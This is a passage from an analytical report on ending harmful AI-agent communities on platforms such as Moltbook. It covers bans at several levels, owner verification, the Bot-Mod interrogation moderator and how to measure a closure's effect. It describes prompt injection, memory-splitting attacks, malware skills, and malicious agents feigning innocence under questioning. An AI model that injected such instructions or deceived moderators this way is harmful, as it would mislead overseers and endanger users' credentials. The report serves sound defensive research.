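Removing a random tenth of the accounts would probably also have reduced the spread by about a tenth, so choosing the most toxic accounts may have added little. None of the measures closed a community, and removed accounts could not return. The simulation also covered only connections between followers, which would have accounted for just 8–24% of the hateful posts' real spread even if every follower had reposted. Huang thinks Bluesky's feeds accounted for most of the rest and calls the results hypotheses for platforms to test.

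Simulated users also don't reliably behave like people. When Huang asked the model to play a user, it often refused to repost hateful content, and the harmless post spread far more, so Huang had to ask it to predict the user's behaviour instead. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents imitating real users were rarely toxic until the researchers included examples of those users' comments. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (2025) failed to reproduce real patterns of toxicity even with uncensored models. The simulated Voat forum in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) had more toxic opening posts and fewer toxic replies than the real one.

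Even a simulation that imitated Reddit's users perfectly would be evidence about people, not about deployed agents, which follow their own instructions, run on their own schedules and have operators who can restart them. Simulations can show how a model reacts to a hostile message, but not whether an operator will bring back a banned agent.

### Verdicts by mechanism

| Mechanism | What is known about agents | Does the human finding carry over? |
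|---|---|---|
| Effort of starting again | Operators can restart an agent within minutes unless the platform makes it harder | Probably not |
| Smaller audience | Fewer readers limit the harm, but votes have no clear effect on what agents write | Probably for reach, probably not for motivation |
| Regrouping through friends and leaders | Few mutual ties and no lasting leaders on Moltbook; a feed or shared operator can reunite agents | Probably not |
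| Adapting to a new forum | Agents respond at once to what they read, with little sign of lasting change | Partly, depending on their instructions |
| Correction by other members | Agents sometimes object, with little visible effect | Probably only weakly |
| Grievance and hardening | Agents can write complaints, but nobody has measured their behaviour after a ban | Unknown |
| Loss of interest | Neglected agents may not return; profitable or malicious ones have more reason to | Probably for casual operators only |
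| Copied instructions and stored memory | Both can outlast the banned account | No close human parallel |

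## At what level can a harmful agent community be ended?

When a platform closes a forum or bans an account, the operator of an AI agent still has the agent's instructions, computer and language model. Other people and companies, such as hosting companies and model providers, control some of these and can sometimes do more to stop the harm than the platform can. But a mistake by a hosting company or model provider can affect many more people than a single account ban. An operator who runs a downloadable model on their own computer doesn't depend on either kind of company.

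Nobody has measured how long operators take to replace most of these things, so the times in the table are estimates.

| Level | Who can act | What the operator loses | Time to replace | Who a mistake harms | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum | The platform | A meeting place | Minutes | Harmless users of the forum | Moltbook's rule against promoting cryptocurrency in its general forum |
| Account | The platform | One agent's name, followers and history | Minutes, if software can sign up | One agent's owner | mastodon.social's suspension of Andy |
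| Operator | The platform, if it knows who owns which agents | All their agents on that platform | As long as it takes to get a new identity | Owners of hijacked agents | Moltbook's reset of March 2026 |
| Instruction file | Whoever publishes or distributes it | A source of instructions for many agents | Minutes; old copies still work | Everyone who uses the file for harmless work | Malicious add-ons for OpenClaw |
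| Hosting | The company that runs the agents | The running agents | Hours or days, if the operator kept a copy | Other customers, if the whole service stops | iLands, which limited its agents' emails but kept them running |
| Model | The company that sells access to it | The model that writes the agent's posts | Minutes to hours, with another model | Customers with legitimate uses | OpenAI's bans of October 2026 |

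### Forums and accounts

Agents on Moltbook could open forums almost as easily as their owners could register agents. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported nearly 15,000 forums five days after work on the site began, about one for every eight posts. Agents that lost a forum could have continued in another immediately. Reddit kept r/fatpeoplehate closed partly by banning its copies, but Moltbook would need software to find copies because agents can create them at any hour.

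An account ban does even less against someone who owns many agents. At Wiz's average of 88 agents per person, a platform banning agents one by one would need 88 bans to remove one owner.

### The owners of Moltbook's agents

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired its founders, according to the Associated Press' *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). Meta executive Vishal Shah described the site as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners" in an internal message quoted in Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook*.

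On 16 March Moltbook cancelled the agents' existing access keys. According to the news site Claw Times, owners had to accept new terms and complete human verification before their agents could return. Claw Times links the reset to the open database that Wiz had found, but Moltbook had fixed that leak in early February.

The new terms make people fully responsible for what their agents do. DigitalToday reports that the previous terms placed responsibility for an agent's posts on the agent. Owners must now be at least 13 and still need an X account to sign up.

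In early June, Moltbook's home page listed 2,895,874 registered agents, of which 206,839 (7%) were human-verified. Many of the others had probably never been used, since only 12% of registered agents were active in Ayan's data from the site's first months.

Knowing who owns an agent lets Moltbook ban the owner. But if the human verification requires only an X account, a banned owner could return with a new one.

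Even so, banning owners could be worthwhile, because a single operator can cause much of the harm. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 prompt injection attacks in the site's first 72 hours. Prompt injection is text written to make an AI agent treat it as an instruction, for example to upvote a post or follow an account. Researchers found that one actor was responsible for most of the attacks they observed.

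Owners can also be innocent of what their agents post. If Moltbook had banned owners for their agents' posts while its database was open to intruders, a person with one hijacked agent could have lost all their other agents.

### Instruction files

New agents joined Moltbook by reading an instruction file on its website, as the programmer Simon Willison described at the launch. Moltbook could therefore change what thousands of agents did by editing its files, as long as the agents kept fetching them. Agents had already followed the steps in its checklist closely.

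Moltbook has no such control over files from elsewhere. OpenClaw's users can add abilities to their agents by installing "skills", packages of instructions and software from an online marketplace. Tran reports that researchers found malware in hundreds of them, including some that stole passwords saved in web browsers. The marketplace can delete a malicious skill to stop new downloads, but copies remain on users' computers. The skill's author can also upload it again under another name.

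A file's effects may also remain in an agent's memory after the file is deleted. Platformer quotes a warning from the security company Palo Alto Networks that an attacker can split a harmful instruction into harmless-looking pieces, which an agent saves at different times and later puts together. By then, the posts or files they came from may be gone.

Mistakes at this level can affect many people at once. If a marketplace removed a popular skill because of a false alarm, agents that relied on it for ordinary tasks could stop working properly on every platform.

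### Hosting companies and model providers

iLands pays for the computers that run its agents, so it could have stopped all 27,000 of them when people complained about their emails. It gave recipients a way to unsubscribe instead. Most of Moltbook's agents run on software that owners install themselves. Platformer reports that Matt Schlicht, one of the site's founders, bought a new computer for his own agent. No hosting company could have switched that agent off. Companies that serve a forum, like those that withdrew from Kiwi Farms, can take it offline but can't stop agents running on their owners' computers.

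Most operators also depend on a model provider, the company whose language model writes the agent's text. According to Platformer, many of Moltbook's agents used Anthropic's Claude. A provider can cut an operator off from its model on every platform at once. It can also recognise a returning agent more easily than a forum can, because it receives the agent's instructions with each request, while a forum receives only the posts. But looking for harmful agents this way means inspecting what customers send, including private documents.

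OpenAI took this kind of action against Russian and Iranian influence campaigns, announcing on 8 October 2026 that it had banned accounts behind them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (The Record, 2026) describes the campaigns. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

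The bans took ChatGPT away from these operators, but OpenAI could not close the research centre or withdraw the articles. The campaigns also relied on people who used a chatbot as one of several tools, so these cases don't show how quickly the operator of an agent community would switch to another model.

Switching is easiest with downloadable models, because nobody can withdraw a copy that an operator already has. Even small ones can produce harmful posts that are hard to recognise. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three downloadable models with seven or eight billion parameters to play covert advertisers, spammers and other malicious agents. Its results imply that a moderating program that read only the posts and comments caught about half of the malicious ones. For this kind of harm, a provider's ban may therefore do little to hinder the operator.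 A ban should matter more when an agent needs a stronger model than the operator can download and run.

### Identifiers for agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed in *IDs for AI Systems* that each running instance of an AI system have an identifier, which would be more informative than an account name. People dealing with the system could use the identifier to look up information about that instance, such as whom to contact if it malfunctioned.

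Giving each instance an identifier doesn't stop re-instantiation, because the restarted agent could get a new one. The identifier has to be tied to something the operator can't easily replace. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses linking agents to the identity of a person or company that can answer for their actions.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) explains how to link an agent to the person who authorised it by extending the technology that lets people log in to one website with an account from another. One credential identifies the person, a second identifies the agent, and a third records what the person has authorised the agent to do. A forum that required all three could reject a new agent from someone it had already banned.

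Verifying owners raises the cost of returning after a ban, but the number of agents per owner matters as much as the price of an identity. Suppose a new verified identity costs $5 and each agent earns 40 cents a day. An operator with one agent needs 12.5 days to recover the $5, so returning is unprofitable if the platform bans the agent within a week. An operator with 88 agents on the same identity recovers it in less than three and a half hours. Verifying owners would therefore do little against profitable operators unless the platform also limited how many agents each owner could run.

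Linking agents to verified owners would reduce honest owners' privacy. An agent may write about its owner's health, work or politics, and the link would connect all of that to a real person. Tran notes that Moltbook's open database exposed almost 35,000 owners' email addresses. A leak of identity documents would do more damage. People without suitable documents might also be unable to run an agent.

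*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to reveal less. A trusted issuer, such as a government, would give each person one credential. The holder could use it to prove to a website that they are a real person without disclosing their name. The website would recognise a returning holder, but two websites couldn't compare records to find out that they had the same visitor. Friedman and Resnick's proposal of one pseudonym per person in each community works much the same way.

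A forum could then permanently ban an owner whose name it never learned. But the same privacy would let the owner start again on any other forum, so displacement would remain possible. An operator could also buy or borrow other people's credentials.

### Questioning an agent about its purpose

Owner verification can't identify a harmful agent whose owner has never been caught. Al-Lawati and colleagues developed Bot-Mod, a program that questions an agent after it submits a post or comment and estimates the agent's purpose. Bot-Mod classifies the purpose as either harmless participation in the discussion or one of four harmful ones: covertly promoting a product, pushing a political agenda, getting others to reveal information or do something, or spamming.

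A language model first estimates the probability of each purpose from the post alone. Bot-Mod then asks up to three questions, each based on a technique from investigative interviewing:

1. A question the agent is unlikely to expect, about how it decided what to write or where to post.
2. A request for details that someone could check, such as the links it has shared.
3. A confident claim about the agent's hidden purpose, which it is invited to correct.

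Each type has four versions, and Bot-Mod picks one at random so that an agent can't prepare for the exact wording.

Bot-Mod doesn't ask whether an answer sounds honest. It tells the moderating model to play an agent with each of the five purposes in turn, and measures how probable the model finds the answer in each role. Some roles make almost any answer look likely, so it subtracts the typical score for that role and question. It then updates the probability of each purpose:

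new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × (score of this answer − typical score))

The score is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, the short pieces of text a language model processes. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so the five probabilities add up to 1. The researchers chose the value 15.4 using training examples.

Suppose Bot-Mod considers only two purposes, and assigns a 60% probability to harmless participation and 40% to covert promotion. If the agent's answer scores 0.05 above the typical value for a promoter and exactly the typical value for a harmless agent, the probability of covert promotion is multiplied by 2.16. Rescaling the two probabilities to add up to 100% then puts covert promotion at 59%, up from 40%. Bot-Mod stops early if the probability that the agent is harmless, or the probability that it is malicious, reaches 98%. Otherwise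 it decides after three questions, and flags the agent if the four malicious purposes have a combined probability of at least 50%.

The researchers tested this on agents they created, because nobody knows the true purpose of most real agents on Moltbook. They took five purposes from a study of real Moltbook posts, had GPT-5 write instructions for agents with each purpose, and ran the agents on the three downloadable models. The agents wrote comments replying to real Moltbook posts. One test used the seven forums that the training examples came from, and the other used six new ones.

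| | Familiar forums | New forums |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious items caught | 67% | 58% |
| Harmless items wrongly flagged | 9.1% | 7.0% |
| Overall score from the post or comment alone | 0.610 | 0.604 |
| Overall score after questioning | 0.736 | 0.684 |

The overall score combines how well Bot-Mod separated malicious from harmless agents and how well it identified the type of malicious purpose. Questioning helped most with comments, which are shorter and reveal less than posts. But comments also produced more false alarms. In the familiar forums, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 14.6% of harmless comments, compared with 3.6% of harmless posts. The request for checkable details contributed almost nothing.

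Bot-Mod had the most difficulty recognising agents that were trying to get information out of others. Their answers provided little evidence in familiar forums and slightly misleading evidence in new ones. This weakness is serious because some of these agents seek passwords and access keys.

When the researchers also told the malicious agents to act harmless if a moderator questioned them, Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them, apparently because their sudden claims of innocence did not resemble ordinary participants' answers. A language model that only read and judged the same kind of conversation caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer than it had without that instruction. The test used small models and a single added instruction, so a more capable agent might act harmless more convincingly.

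Most of Bot-Mod's flags could be wrong on a real platform, where malicious items may be rarer than the roughly 43% in the familiar-forum test. If only 5% of 1,000 submissions were malicious, Bot-Mod would catch about 34 of the 50 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 86 of the 950 harmless ones. With repeated questioning, 61% of harmless agents would be flagged at least once after ten submissions if errors were independent. Bot-Mod is therefore better suited to choosing which agents a person should examine than to banning them automatically.

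It also has limited power against operators who can replace agents within minutes. If Bot-Mod missed a third of malicious submissions at random, an operator would need about three new agents on average to get one post through. In practice the errors would probably not be random, because copies of the same agent tend to give similar answers, so Bot-Mod might catch nearly all copies of one agent and miss nearly all copies of another.

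Each decision takes about 18 requests to the moderating model, so checking all 4.4 million comments that Moltbook received on its busiest day would have taken about 80 million. Requiring 90% certainty instead of 98% would cut the average number of questions from 2.9 to 1.8. It would separate malicious from harmless agents about as well, but identify the type of purpose less accurately.

### Admitting or excluding AI agents

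A server can avoid judging an agent's purpose by excluding all AI agents, as the Mastodon servers mastodon.social and datasci.social do. Andy reports that most other Mastodon servers accepted it.

Excluding agents simplifies the moderators' decision. Once they know that a program runs an account, they don't have to judge whether the account is harmful, a judgment Bot-Mod often got wrong even after three questions. Members may also have joined to talk to people, in which case even a polite and useful agent is unwelcome.

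But the rule is easiest to enforce against agents that identify themselves, as Andy did. If a server removes every labelled agent but finds only one in five unlabelled ones, operators have a good reason to drop the label. The rule might then mostly remove honest agents and make the rest harder to find.

A server that accepts labelled agents can limit how often they post, let members hide them, and contact their operators when something goes wrong. But a label doesn't show an agent's intentions, and a spammer can use one too. Accepting labelled agents makes most sense for a server that can check who operates them and has moderators with time to handle complaints.

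Small communities may not have that time. Willison (2025) quotes Kyle Kingsbury, who screens applications to a small Mastodon community. Kingsbury suspected that a market research company, or a contractor working for it, was using a language model to study the server, write a plausible application and post links to the company's reports. Kingsbury did not have the time or energy to keep screening out such attacks, and said that a wrong decision "costs a real human being their connection to a niche community".

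A flood of applications makes even careful screening unreliable. Suppose ten people and 100 programs apply, and a moderator judges 90% of each group correctly. The moderator wrongly rejects one person and admits nine people and ten programs, so more than half of the new members are programs.

### Wrongful bans

Automated bans can punish people who did nothing wrong, as happened in 2026 on Discord, a chat service popular with gamers. Discord's software compares uploaded images with known illegal ones, including images of child sexual abuse, and sometimes mistakes harmless pictures for them. *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that the software flagged grid-like pictures such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots.

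A match should only have blocked further image uploads until staff had checked it. Because of a bug, the system banned the accounts immediately. A second bug kept them banned even after staff had found the images harmless, so human review is useful only if the reviewers' decisions take effect. *A bug in Discord's safety systems incorrectly banned accounts since May* (Washenko, 2026) puts the number of wrongful bans at around 8,200. *Discord出大包...AI誤判近萬人被封鎖 傳Minecraft截圖也不行* (楊, 2026) reports that about 200 more followed in a single weekend and that Discord has since restored all the accounts.

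Where accounts are easy to replace, the operator of a harmful agent loses little from a ban, but a person banned by mistake may wait weeks to recover their friends, messages and reputation. A stricter automatic system could therefore hurt innocent users more than the operators it is meant to stop.

Meta, which now runs Moltbook, has faced similar complaints about Facebook and Instagram. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that more than 60,000 people signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. In March 2026 Meta had announced that it would give AI a larger role in bans and appeals. It says its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also says older tools were responsible for the five bans the *New York Times* asked about.

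A lower error rate doesn't guarantee fewer wrongful bans. If the 13% reduction is in mistakes per decision, total mistakes would still rise once the new tools made over 15% more decisions than staff had.

Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a group called JuneteenthNY. It accused her of posting child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over her accounts. She sent identity documents and contacted Meta's employees, but recovered the accounts only after the *New York Times* intervened. If a platform banned owners along with their agents, the same mistake would also remove every agent the person ran.

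## How could a platform test whether closing an agent community worked?

To find out whether a closure reduced harm, a platform has to follow the operators behind the accounts and estimate how much harm they would have caused without it. Looking only at the banned accounts would show complete success even if every agent returned under a new account, because a banned account can't post.

### An invented example

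Suppose 400 accounts run by 20 operators publish 10,000 harmful posts a week in a forum. The platform closes the forum and bans all 400 accounts. New accounts linked to the same operators then publish 4,500 harmful posts a week elsewhere on the platform, and harmful posts on another site rise by 1,500 a week. Meanwhile, harmful posts in similar forums that stayed open fall by 10%, so the closed forum would probably have had 9,000 a week if it had stayed open.

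expected = 10,000 × 0.9 = 9,000

remaining = 0 + 4,500 + 1,500 = 6,000

reduction = (9,000 − 6,000) / 9,000 = 33%

The same closure looks more successful if the platform leaves something out:

| What the platform counts | Harmful posts remaining | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Banned accounts only | 0 of 10,000 | 100% |
| All the operators' accounts on the platform | 4,500 of 9,000 | 50% |
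| The platform and the other site, ignoring the general decline | 6,000 of 10,000 | 40% |
| The platform and the other site, allowing for the decline | 6,000 of 9,000 | 33% |

### Why the operator is the unit

The operator decides whether a banned agent returns and much of what it writes. According to *When Agents Talk*, people set their Moltbook agents' beliefs, tone and topics through the files they write for them. So in the example, 20 people made these decisions for 400 accounts.

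Counting accounts also makes the result look more certain than it is, because an operator who shuts down 20 agents has made only one decision. If a single operator wrote 3,000 of the 6,000 remaining posts and then stopped posting for unrelated reasons, the measured reduction would rise from 33% to 67%. A platform should report how many operators returned as well as how much they posted, and combine results from several closures before drawing conclusions.

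Lin and Misra (2020), in *The Identity Fragmentation Bias*, measured a similar error in advertising. They split each of 391,195 customer records from an online shop into three, as if every customer's phone, computer and tablet belonged to a different person. The estimated effects of advertisements rose by 40–88%, and the margins of error shrank because there seemed to be three times as many customers. In other data the same mistake could make an effect look smaller than it is, or look reversed.

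### Preparing the test

The platform should decide which harm to count, such as scams or harassment, before it closes anything, and keep the same definition and software throughout. It should count comments as well as posts. Only about a fifth of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues rated as malicious on Moltbook appeared under malicious posts.

A platform needs several weeks of activity data from before the closure because activity on agent platforms swings widely. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted up to 148,897 new posts a day on Moltbook in mid-February 2026, but an average of 12,176 a day in the week before 25 February. A platform that used the peak as its baseline would have measured a 92% fall even if it had closed no forums.

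Comparison forums can correct for such swings, but suitable ones may be scarce. Of Moltbook's 5,400 forums, more than a third contained only one post, and only 863 had enough posts for topic analysis. The general forum, where most posts appeared, had no counterpart. Choosing forums with similar amounts and types of harm in the weeks before the closure would be better than matching them by name, because names can be misleading. The chess forum, for example, covered a wide range of topics but not chess.

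If several forums deserve closure, the platform can close them a few weeks apart, in random order. It can then estimate the effect with difference-in-differences, using the forums still awaiting closure to estimate what would have happened without it. If harmful activity falls after each closure in turn, the falls are unlikely to have another common cause. The delay is tolerable for repetitive advertising, but forums that produce threats or password theft should close at once, even if that weakens the comparison.

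The comparison fails if banned operators move into the waiting forums. Suppose posts in those forums would otherwise have fallen from 10,000 to 9,000, but 900 of the 4,500 returning posts in the example appear there. Posts then fall by only 1%, so the platform estimates that the closed forum would have had 9,900 posts if it had stayed open, and calculates a reduction of 39% instead of 33%. To avoid this, the platform should compare forums that share few operators. If forums share many operators, it should close them on the same day.

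The platform must also start recording activity on other sites before the closure. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* found 6,922 posts and comments in the Voat counterpart of r/MillionDollarExtreme in the 90 days after Reddit banned it, but had none in its data for the 90 days before, so it could not measure a change. The platform should count only the activity that another site gained beyond what it would have gained without the closure. This count will still miss private channels, so the true reduction may be smaller than the measured one.

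### Linking returning agents to earlier ones

**Ownership records** are the most direct evidence that two accounts have the same owner. The accounts may share a verified owner, a payment method or an internet address. But Niverthi and colleagues note that two people in the same place can have the same address. Agents run by one hosting company might also share addresses. Records can also fail to show a common owner, because one person can register each agent with a different X account.

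**Characteristic language** can link accounts even when no record shows that they share an owner. On Wikipedia, Niverthi and colleagues found that a banned account and its successor shared about 12% of their combined vocabulary, compared with 5% for unrelated pairs. When their program was given a successor and a list of possible predecessors, it nearly always ranked the correct predecessor at or near the top.

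Agents' language is less distinctive than people's. Li found that Moltbook's agents did not develop consistent topics or styles of their own, as people usually do. Li attributed four accounts to one operator because of their timing, but their comments were no more alike than those of ordinary commenters.

Unrelated agents can also write in similar styles. A program described in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026) scored 0.978 out of 1 at recognising which language model had written a political text. Software that links accounts by style might therefore attribute two strangers' accounts to one operator because both use the same model. Feng and colleagues found that agents adopt the conventions of the forums where they post. An operator can also copy instructions that someone else has published.

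The vocabulary signatures of Trujillo and colleagues would reduce this problem because they exclude expressions that agents use everywhere, including those in the platform's instructions. They would still include phrases typical of a model that is common in the closed forum but rare elsewhere, as well as slogans that outsiders copy from the forum.

**Posting rhythm** is useful when accounts act together. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) divided time into ten-minute windows and found 160 pairs of Moltbook agents whose active windows mostly matched. One pair shared 61 of 64 windows. But unrelated agents can also match, because agents often follow the same schedule. If two strangers' agents each post exactly every 30 minutes, they have a one-in-three chance of always posting in the same windows. Measuring rhythm also requires a history of posts, and 82% of the authors in Li's data had posted fewer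 than five times.

Zerhoudi and colleagues identified the ten most harmful authors in their study. For six of them, harmful material made up between 63.5% and 65.4% of what each wrote. If one operator ran all six, that person was responsible for 13% of the harmful material in the study. But six people using the same model and similar instructions might have produced the same figures, so the similarity does not establish that the six shared an operator.

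### How wrong links change the result

A platform that requires several kinds of evidence before linking accounts will avoid some false links between accounts but miss more real ones. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies*, looked for coordinated Moltbook accounts using four signals: very high volume, posts less than a second apart, near-identical text, and groups of agents posting in one thread within seconds. At least one signal flagged 66.1% of agents, at least two flagged 37.0%, and three or more flagged under 0.1%. In a hand check of 200 flagged accounts, 94% of the flags were correct, but the researchers could not measure how many coordinated accounts they had missed. Rapid posting is also weak evidence of a shared operator on a site where software is supposed to run every account.

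False links between agents and operators make a closure look less effective than it was. Suppose agents with no connection to the 20 operators copy the closed forum's slogans and write 900 harmful posts a week. If the platform attributes these posts to the operators, the remaining total rises from 6,000 to 6,900 and the measured reduction falls from 33% to 23%. Missed links make the closure look more effective. If the platform recognises only 3,000 of the 4,500 returning posts, the measured reduction rises from 33% to 50%.

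A platform that knows its error rates can correct for them:

returning posts = linked posts × share of linked posts that are correct / share of returning posts found

If the platform links 4,000 posts to returning accounts, is right about 90% of them, and finds 80% of all posts by returning accounts, the estimated total is 4,000 × 0.9 / 0.8 = 4,500. People can estimate the 90% figure by checking a sample. The platform could estimate the 80% figure by testing its method on accounts already known to share an owner, but the result will probably be too high, because owners who are open about their accounts are easier to link than those who hide. On Wikipedia, returning accounts that lasted longer than their predecessors had names less similar to their predecessors' than other returning accounts did, and they used fewer swear words than before.

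The share of proposed links that are wrong also depends on how many returning agents there are to find. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026), the best method found up to 68% of matches between people's accounts, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. But in most of these tests, every account had a true match. Suppose 100 of 10,000 new accounts belong to returning operators, and a program finds 68% of them but wrongly links 1% of the others. It would produce 68 correct links and 99 false ones.

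Lin and Misra show that partly linked data can be worse than unlinked data, so they recommend reporting the share of records that were matched. They also propose measuring groups large enough to contain all of a person's identities, so that the identities don't need to be linked. A platform could apply this by counting every harmful post that promotes the same scam or attacks the same victim, whoever wrote it. This count would include imitators, as it should if the closure inspired them by drawing attention to the forum. But if the group is much larger than the closed forum, ordinary fluctuations may hide the closure's effect.

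### Protecting operators' privacy

The evidence that links two agents can also reveal who runs them. Lermen and colleagues removed names and other direct identifiers from the profiles of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, then asked an AI agent to identify them by searching the web. It identified 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at $1–4 per profile. These users had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

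A platform can run the test without learning anyone's legal name. It can replace each owner's details with a random code, restrict access to the list that matches codes to owners, delete that list when the test ends, and publish only totals. On other sites, it can count harmful posts without trying to identify their authors. It should keep the test separate from enforcement, because evidence linking accounts to an owner may be reliable enough for calculating an average but too weak to justify banning someone.

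### How long to watch

Agents can return within minutes, so the platform should count new accounts and harmful posts hourly at first, then daily for a month, then weekly. A test that stopped after a day would catch automated returns but miss operators who had not yet noticed the ban. Human operators can take much longer to return. Among banned Wikipedia editors who came back, the median time to return was almost five days, but the standard deviation was 255 days. Among the co-active Reddit users whom Russo and colleagues studied, 84% first posted on the new site between weeks 8 and 12 after the ban, although many other members moved at once.

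Three months is therefore a reasonable minimum for measuring the effects of a closure, with another check after six. The forums used for comparison have to stay open for as long. If a platform closes four forums four weeks apart, only the last stays open for the full twelve weeks after the first closes, so the platform should keep some similar forums open throughout if the harm is mild enough.

Comparison forums matter more the longer the test runs, because most agents may stop posting even without a closure, as they did on Moltbook. The platform can also change everyone's behaviour. When, around 1 March, Moltbook told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. A platform should avoid such changes during the test if possible.

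### Reading the result

The verdict depends on both the total and where the harm occurs. These invented results all start from the 9,000 harmful posts a week that the platform expected without a closure:

| Verdict | Same operators on the platform | Gain on other sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large reduction | 1,500 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Mostly displacement to other sites | 1,000 | 7,500 | 8,500 |
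| Almost no effect | 8,800 | 100 | 8,900 |
| Increase | 6,000 | 5,000 | 11,000 |

In the main example, half of the expected harm returned to the platform under new accounts, a sixth moved to another site, and a third disappeared. If the boundary is drawn around the platform, the displacement ratio is 0.33, because harmful posts fell by 4,500 on the platform and rose by 1,500 on the other site.

Before the closure, the platform should also decide how large a reduction would justify closing a forum. Suppose it chooses 20%. If the plausible range for the reduction is 25–40%, the closure worked. If the range is −5% to 8%, any benefit was too small to justify the closure. A range from −10% to 60% would be inconclusive. A single closure with only 20 operators could easily produce a range that wide.
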